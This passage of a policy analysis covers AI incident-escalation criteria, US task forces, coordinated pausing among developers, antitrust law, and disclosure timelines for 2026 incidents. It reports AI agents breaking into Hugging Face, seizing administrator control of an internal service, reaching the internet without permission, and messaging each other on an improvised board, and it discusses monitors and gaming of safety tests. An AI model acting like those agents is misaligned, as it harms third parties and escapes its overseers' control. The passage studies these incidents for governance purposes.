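Once an incident has passed the first two questions, the assessor escalates it on a single "escalate" answer rather than adding up a score. The third question exists because a developer can see that someone has stolen its model but usually cannot see what the thief does with it, and the damage may be irreversible by the time there is proof of harm. There is a precedent in international health rules, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

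The time limits in the fourth question depend on what the incidents have in common. The limit is about 30 days for incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, because these tend to happen close together. It is 60 days for incidents involving systems that people use in similar ways, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different companies' models, because those links take longer to notice.

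Gomez and colleagues measure permanent damage with a quantity D, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover. D is 0 if everything can be recovered and 1 if nothing can. The assessor estimates D separately for four layers: halting the harmful process, regaining control, repairing the technology and repairing the effects on society. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights to an unknown server. Engineers might close the leak within an hour, so D is near 0 for halting the theft. But if they can never control the copy, D is 1 for control, and the method then sets D to 1 for the two later layers as well. Early estimates use the worst value that fits the evidence, because officials who downgrade a case too soon may permanently lose options.

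### What the tests showed

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

Five incidents were classed as "escalate". In one, hackers linked to China had used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, thousands of users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Two others were classed as alerts, including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The remaining three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

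One of the discarded cases, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, is hard to reconcile with the criteria. The researchers included it to test the exclusion of military systems, but their framework excludes no field, and an assessor who followed the table would probably reach "escalate" at the fifth question.

The exercise is better evidence that officials could answer the questions than that the answers are right. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they had no independent verdict on the ten cases to compare their answers with. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently and recommend exercises with a wider group.

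The tests exposed a problem for any system that relies on developers' reports. Two of the escalated cases were Russian disinformation campaigns that produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them. The office that receives developers' reports therefore also needs contacts with people who don't work with frontier models.

The result can also depend on when assessors apply the criteria. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI did not have control of its agents, which would mean immediate escalation under the third question. Once OpenAI had stopped them, the answer to that question became "no", and the later questions might have led only to an alert. The criteria would be safer if assessors also had to ask whether the developer had lacked control at any point.

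The criteria were also not meant for findings like Larkspur's. There has been no incident or near miss, and nobody has received help with a weapon. An assessor who applied the criteria literally would therefore discard the virus result, and other governments would not hear about it.

### The White House task force

Existing arrangements are much less complete than either design. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor.

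The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These subjects cover much of the 2024 proposal's list of threats, but commissioning the report does not put anyone in charge of those threats.

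Shortly before the meeting, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* describes a demand that companies report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, and treats it as the first binding message to the industry. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. UA.News adds that no details were available on how the government would check compliance or punish a company that did not report.

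"Binding" therefore seems too strong. Stan notes that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton was still saying that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company might comply anyway, for fear of losing government contracts or of another sudden order like the one that suspended Anthropic's models in June. But the government probably could not fine a company for ignoring a press statement if the company had broken no other rule.

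Michael's job is to build the reporting system, which Stan says should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. CNA reported that on 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. No reporting standard appears to be public yet.

The important detail in the coming standard will be whether it covers test results. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are mostly incidents that have already happened, so Larkspur's virus result would have to count as one of the "other issues", and a company that wanted to keep quiet could easily decide that it did not.

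### Who can safely tell the government

The task force also gives companies reasons to distrust it. Clayton wants candid discussions with them but has also called the government the "cop on the beat". Ferguson's commission can take companies to court, so a frank report may carry the same legal risk here as it does in the states.

Clayton can reasonably answer that companies were slow to report when nobody was policing them. O'Brien and colleagues would handle the conflict by having the coordinator receive and sort reports under legal protection, while other agencies act on them. Companies would be protected from liability for the act of sharing, and their trade secrets would be exempt from public records requests. Companies would probably report more frankly under this arrangement if they believed the protection would last.

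The main American model for such protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about digital threats with one another and the government. It also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. When the task force met on 12 November, the Act was due to expire in December. Members also discussed how to encourage power companies, banks and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, which will be harder if the Act expires.

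Suppose an electricity company finds an AI agent in its network on a Friday evening. If the Act is in force, its security team can send the traces to CISA and other electricity companies that night. If the Act has lapsed, the team may have to wait until Monday for a lawyer to decide whether the monitoring was legal and whether sharing the results creates a liability. By then, the agent could have reached several more companies.

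Renewing the Act would not be enough for AI, because it deals with cyber threats and offers little to a developer whose model can help make a biological virus. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to use the Act as the template for a new law on dangerous AI abilities.

### Who receives reports today

Several offices already receive reports or are preparing to, and their powers differ widely.

| Receiver | What it receives | What it can make a developer do |
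| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Mandatory incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing to the model; the Attorney General can sue over violations |
| EU AI Office | Serious-incident reports and Model Reports | Provide information and access; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| CAISSI and the NSA | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses | Nothing under the voluntary guidance |
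| Michael's planned system | Early warnings from developers | Not yet decided |

SB 53 does not set a deadline for California's Office of Emergency Services to review an incident report or require the Office to alert any particular agency. An official who received Larkspur's two-sentence report about falsified logs would have to judge an unfamiliar technical danger and decide whom to alert, with little guidance from the law.

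The EU has the strongest powers, but the AI Act gives its officials little help in ranking incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Act treats the spread of risk across borders as a property of models and does not explain how to assess the spread of a particular incident. A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights may be a sound legal category of serious incident, but an engineer responding to a monitoring alert cannot easily test for one. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable signs beforehand.

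After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST published a road map for updating its main incident-response guide, MeriTalk reports. It also plans to set up a standing community to run exercises and share lessons, and a group of organisations that build or test highly capable agents. Workshop participants warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also saw a conflict between collecting evidence and protecting privacy, since the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain users' private information.

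This work should help companies and agencies that already know they are responsible for handling an incident. However, the road map sets no deadlines, and NIST cannot assign a threat to another department.

### No owner for some threats

The United States has CISA, the NSA and extensive experience to draw on when responding to cyberattacks. It appears to have nothing comparable for a model that helps with biological attacks or escapes its developer's control. HHS would be a sensible agency to handle biological findings, but developers have no public instruction to send them there.

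New bodies can make this more confusing. On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which deals with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who exploit American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That makes it clearer who handles misuse by criminals. But until a developer knows whether an attacker was behind an agent's actions, the case could belong to the Justice Department, Michael's system or CAISSI, and each might assume another was handling it.

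Under a simple rule, the first office to receive a report would be responsible for it until another office accepted it in writing. This would solve most of the problem. The White House could adopt the rule without waiting for Congress, and the written record would show which office had held a delayed report.

### Authority to act before harm

In the United States, the offices that receive reports cannot order a developer to restrict a model because of a test result. The June suspension of Anthropic's models apparently relied on export law, which Congress did not write for this purpose.

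The receiving office doesn't need the power to restrict models, and companies will probably be more candid with an office that can't restrict theirs. In Larkspur's case, the lead agency, HHS, could have a narrow power to restrict the model, including its use inside Larkspur, for perhaps 30 days while the DNA companies updated their screening. HHS could use this power only after it had confirmed the result and raised it to "Act", and Larkspur could challenge the order in court. The time limit should be short because tests are uncertain and an agency may be too cautious, but those concerns are a poor reason to withhold the power altogether.

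### Enough people to read the reports

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most of that would pay for 15 staff at $400,000 each, including overheads. The total is modest for a government office, but it equals four-fifths of CAISSI's budget, so the centre could hardly take on the job without more money.

If ten of the 15 people assessed reports, they would have about two working days for each of 1,000 reports a year. That might be enough to sort the reports, but not to repeat a difficult test. The estimate covers only findings about abilities. If developers also reported 1,000 near-misses a month, each assessor would have to deal with more than five every working day.

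Even careful sorting produces mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are urgent, and the staff recognise 90% of the urgent ones but also mark 10% of the others as urgent. The working groups would receive 116 reports, of which only 18 were urgent, and two urgent reports would stay in the low-priority pile. Rereading a random tenth of that pile would have only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. Telling every sender how the office had ranked its report, and why, would take less work and probably be more effective, because a developer that knew its finding was serious could object.

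### Passing reports across borders

A customer turned away by an American DNA company can order from one in another country. HHS would therefore want to warn foreign suppliers about Larkspur's virus result, but doing so would also reveal to other governments that an American model has this ability. The White House might well hesitate over such a warning, since it has already asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American testers have finished. A rule written in advance could let HHS immediately tell named partners the type of danger and the recommended precaution, while keeping the model's outputs and Larkspur's identity secret.

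Many governments would not know how to respond to such a warning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group is based mainly in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps.

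On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. It is unclear whether they have agreed on which events each must report, how quickly, or who on the other side receives the report.

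The American and Chinese governments will find it much easier to share information about some events than others. If someone stole the weights of an American model and US officials suspected China, calling Beijing would reveal what investigators knew. Runaway agents are a better place to start. Suppose one of Larkspur's agents copied itself to rented servers in Shenzhen. Larkspur could not switch the servers off, and the Chinese authorities might not know what was running on them, so both governments would gain from an immediate call. They could agree now to call whenever an agent from one country is out of control on the other's computers, and test the line with an exercise before they need it.

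## Warning other developers and pausing together

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability can test its own models the same day and stop training them if necessary, while an official usually has to ask a developer to act. Frontier developers have an agreement on warning one another but none on pausing together, although several of their leaders called for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026.

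### When a rival needs to know

Because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, other developers need the prompt, or enough of it to build a filter, before the finder posts it online.

Attackers can also move from one service to another. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, closes the account of a gang that has been using its model to write ransomware. The gang can sign up with another developer the same day, and that developer won't recognise it unless Larkspur passes on details such as payment cards and server addresses. The gang will soon change both, so the warning may be useful for only a few days.

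Rivals also need to know about an ability that their own models are about to reach. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Larkspur's model learns to attack water plants, other companies' models may soon learn to do the same, and those companies need to know what to test for. But the warning could also give a less scrupulous rival an ability to aim for.

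### The 2025 agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
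| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could do large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

The ransomware gang may not fit any of them. If it stole a password or tricked the model past its safeguards, it would count as a threat. If it paid for an account and the model helped when asked, the gang would threaten hospitals and other victims, but not obviously the model.

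Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as writing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A rival could use Larkspur's warning to write a new test for attacks on water plants, but not to train a model to be better at them. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers who know that an ability is possible can't forget it when they plan the next model.

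The Forum describes the first year's results as promising. It says shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped develop resources for dealing with misuse. But it gives no examples and doesn't say how many warnings members shared or how long they took to arrive. Outsiders can't tell whether members have ever shared information about a capability of concern or have mostly exchanged jailbreaks. Publishing yearly totals for each category would show this without helping attackers.

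Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member of the Forum. The Forum wants to bring in more frontier companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Its description of the agreement mentions no duty to act on a warning, so a member could apparently continue training after receiving one.

### A scheme for stopping together

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to connect warnings to action. It has five steps:

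1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building or releasing similar models, restricts access to any that it has already released, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
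5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

The threshold for resuming after a pause may need to be stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Somebody has to decide when developers have met it. The company whose model failed has to find the cause, while its rivals may want to restart sooner because they feel they are losing money over someone else's problem.

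Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, though employees may speak up | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
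| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator, advised by an auditor |

They like the voluntary version least, because a company can ignore public pressure when enough money is at stake. They favour the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, and eventually want a legal duty to pause. They also recommend that the Frontier Model Forum make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. The agreement its members signed in 2025 covers only information sharing.

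In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. The survey is good evidence that the idea sounded reasonable to specialists, but nobody had tried coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that their claims about its benefits rest mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations".

### Agreeing on what counts as failure

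Alaga and Schuett don't specify the danger threshold or how similar two models must be before one's failure stops work on the other. These are probably the hardest parts to write. For example, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, its rivals could have argued for weeks about whether that counted as a failure. They would also have had to judge whether their own models were similar to Astra without seeing how OpenAI had built it.

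A joint pause also makes a wrong test result more disruptive, because it stops every developer instead of one. Suppose five developers each test four safe models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model. The chance of at least one needless joint pause in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a pause also required the model to fail an auditor's repeat test, and the two tests made independent mistakes, the chance would drop to about 5%. But requiring two failures also means missing a larger share of dangerous models. If each test catches 90% of them, only 81% would fail both.

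Companies might also manipulate the test results. A developer that is ahead could declare that a model has failed in order to hold back its rivals, and one that is behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Keeping test questions private and protecting whistleblowers would help.

The developers don't have a single measure of ability that works across companies, though one would simplify the threshold. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that they suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories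 calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

### When each company waits for the other

Suppose Larkspur has one serious rival, Tarn, and both have models with the same dangerous ability. The invented scores below combine a company's profits with how much it values avoiding a disaster. Larkspur's score comes first in each pair.

| | Tarn pauses | Tarn continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
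| Larkspur pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Larkspur continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that pauses alone does worst, because it loses customers and the danger remains. Larkspur does better by matching Tarn, scoring 3 instead of 2 by pausing if Tarn pauses, and 1 instead of 0 by continuing if Tarn continues. Each company therefore pauses only if it expects the other to. If Larkspur thinks Tarn will pause with probability p, pausing has an expected score of 3p and continuing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so Larkspur should pause when p is above 50%. Neither company gains by continuing while the other pauses, so an inspector who confirms that both have stopped is enough to keep them paused.

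Now suppose that a company scores 4 instead of 2 by continuing alone, because it can take the other's customers. Larkspur and Tarn then each do better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused. A promise to pause would achieve little, because each company would gain by breaking it in secret.

Verification can still make the pause work if the honest company resumes work as soon as it catches the other cheating. Suppose an inspector catches a secret training run with probability d. The cheating company scores 1 if the inspector catches it immediately and 4 if the inspector never does, for an average of 4 − 3d. This is worse than the 3 it would score by keeping to the pause if d is above one third, so even a fairly unreliable inspection would work. But if the inspector takes until halfway through the pause, a company that is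 caught scores 4 for the first half and 1 for the second, for an average of 2.5. The inspector then has to catch more than two thirds of cheats to make cheating worse than keeping to the pause.

Fudan University describes a proposal in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together if effective verification were in place. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

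### Checking that a rival has stopped

Anthropic's most recent delay shows how little outsiders can see. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

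Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus in October had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This reading seems right. But a rival deciding whether to stop its own training would need more information, including some way to tell whether Anthropic had started again.

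Evaluators working inside each company could verify a pause by checking which large computing jobs were running and asking staff what they were for. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept such evaluators. Alaga and Schuett add that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause, though this would have little effect on a developer with its own data centres.

Inspectors would also need to know which research the pause allowed. A developer that stopped its large runs but kept improving its methods on small models could make a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. Banning all research would prevent that, but it would stop the safety work the pause was for. Some methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, make it both safer and more capable, so engineers could disagree in good faith about whether a project counted as safety research.

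### Developers outside the scheme

Suppose a third company ignores the pause, so that pausing together is worth 0.5 each to Larkspur and Tarn. Both would then rather continue and get 1, no matter how well they can check on each other.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that worries about China catching up were overblown. They expected American pauses to be short, chip export controls to hold Chinese companies back, and fear of their government to make those companies wary of building frontier language models. The argument about short pauses still has some force, but the one about wariness now looks weak. Amodei now says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working, a six-week pause would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead.

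Whether this matters depends on how long a pause has to last. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. This plan avoids waiting for perfect agreement, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing what it would get in return.

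### Competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Alaga and Schuett note that a court may not accept public safety as a defence if it finds the agreement anticompetitive.

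The EU has a similar prohibition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for cooperating on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers could reply that they want to hold back dangerous abilities, not a public benefit as the carmakers did. But the carmakers' cooperation also began with legitimate technical work.

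Lawyers disagree about how great the antitrust risk is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who thinks the companies created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look at whether output falls, whatever the companies' motives, so he thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition.

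Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI but says it doesn't settle questions about how fast companies develop AI or when they release it. Larkspur could therefore probably tell Tarn how a jailbreak works. It would take a much greater risk if it wrote, "We'll hold our release until September if you hold yours."

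AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep smaller rivals out. Two former enforcement chiefs, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, were also sceptical. Kanter argued that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate cooperation on safety because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern.

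A company can also ask the department for a business review, in which officials say whether they intend to challenge a specific plan. A review would help, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming their subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

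The mutual auditor might reduce the antitrust risk, because each developer signs its own contract and never discusses its plans with a rival. Alaga and Schuett thought so, though they stress they are not antitrust experts. But courts have sometimes treated matching contracts with one middleman as an agreement between the competitors, and this arrangement works only if every company knows that the others have signed. A pause required by law avoids the problem, because the companies make no agreement with each other.

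### Pausing alone in 2026

OpenAI stopped some work in the summer because of the Astra finding and the Hugging Face break-in. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also paused some testing that summer after its own incidents. These pauses resemble the individual step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but they did not commit any other developer to stop.

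Anthropic's promises have moved in the other direction. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same, which the blog called "a pledge that never has to be kept". Anthropic's shift fits the payoff table, in which a company loses by pausing alone. Yet in November Anthropic delayed its next model, which was close to the pause it no longer promised. Such a delay may do as much good as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals can't plan around it.

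Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work.

### Calls for a common pace

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms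 voluntarily before the government stepped in.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the proposal.

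Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This works for harm that customers notice and suffer themselves, but less well for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim wasn't the one using the model. UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train new models, disagreed with them.

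David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking to limit competition are already ahead. But it is a stronger argument against letting them write the rules in private than against having rules.

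By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Under his proposal, regulators could extend the wait and block the training or use of models without adequate safeguards. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

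The waiting period would start whether or not a model had failed a test, so developers would have no danger threshold to dispute, though somebody would still have to define "much more capable". It would bind American companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme, but not Chinese developers. A company might still use the model for capability research and call it safety research.

As of early December, developers do not appear to have agreed on a joint pause, a shared trigger for one or a way to verify one. The White House accord deals with each company's own controls, and CNA's report of the signatories' December meeting mentions no pause. The auditors that the signatories have promised to hire could help. Each company could let its auditor report publicly, after an announced pause, whether the company had kept to it. Rivals would then have better evidence for deciding whether to trust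 the next pause, and no company would have to share its training schedule in advance.

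## How long disclosure took in the incidents of 2026

Governments and other developers can respond to an incident only after somebody has noticed it and told them. In several of the incidents that became public in 2026, noticing and telling took months. Part of the delay came before anyone detected the incident, and better monitoring would shorten it. The rest came after the developer knew but before it told the victim, and a legal duty to notify victims by a deadline might shorten that.

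### The dates

The table gives the five dates for each case. Notification here means the first notice to the affected organisation. A question mark means the accounts cited in this section do not give the date.

| Developer and case | Event | Detection | Judgement | Notification | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
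| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | ? | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | ? | ? | ? | September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI, two cases of misalignment | ? | 25 May and 9 August | ? | ? | 16 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | ? | ? | ? | 30 July |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | ? | ? | ? | October |
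| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | ? | Early October | October |
| Google, three companies | May | ? | ? | ? | About September |
| Meta, real-world systems | ? | ? | ? | ? | By 26 August |

The judgement column is almost empty, although it would help most in explaining a delay. If a company takes a month to notify a victim, outsiders need the judgement date to tell whether it was investigating the whole time or had its answer in the first week.

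The table is not a ranking, because the companies' timelines are documented in different amounts of detail. OpenAI has the most detailed dates, partly because it published a long technical report and partly because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. Meta has only one date, which doesn't show whether it contacted the victim the same afternoon or much later.

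### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to its own timeline, as summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

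An alert on 19 July about an intrusion into OpenAI's own network led the company to connect its models to the Hugging Face incident, according to its technical report. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

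OpenAI therefore took eight days to notice and one more to tell the victim. One day is very quick compared with other disclosures in 2026. But Hugging Face had already gone public, and OpenAI needed its help to work out what had happened, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would tell a victim that had noticed nothing.

The detection date of 19 July is also generous to OpenAI, because its staff had seen related behaviour three times before the break-in:

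| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response is recorded in the technical report's chronology |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the research network during a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

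The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were. OpenAI now says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is the company's own estimate. Alerting people is also not enough, since those alerted in June let the test run.

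OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, came quickly but gave little detail. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, and The Record pointed out that it did not say how long the agents had had access. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that update with Hugging Face's much fuller account. OpenAI said more at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026) and published the full sequence of events on 26 August, 92 days after staff saw the first warning signs. Axios (2026) reported those signs under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

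Publishing a short notice before a detailed report makes sense, since a company that waited for the full account would have told nobody until late August. But an incident can then seem promptly disclosed even though its most embarrassing part, here the missed warnings, comes out a month later.

### What the independent investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR, the evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

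The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read in the time available, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. A report based only on the first visit would have been weaker, because OpenAI supplied a more complete set of records in August, after the investigators had pointed out gaps.

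OpenAI limited the investigators' review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the signs in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July, and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The investigators could therefore check when the agents acted, but not when OpenAI noticed or why it let the tests continue. Their dates for the attack roughly match those of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face can also confirm the day it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the internal alerts, but these are fairly believable because several of them embarrass the company.

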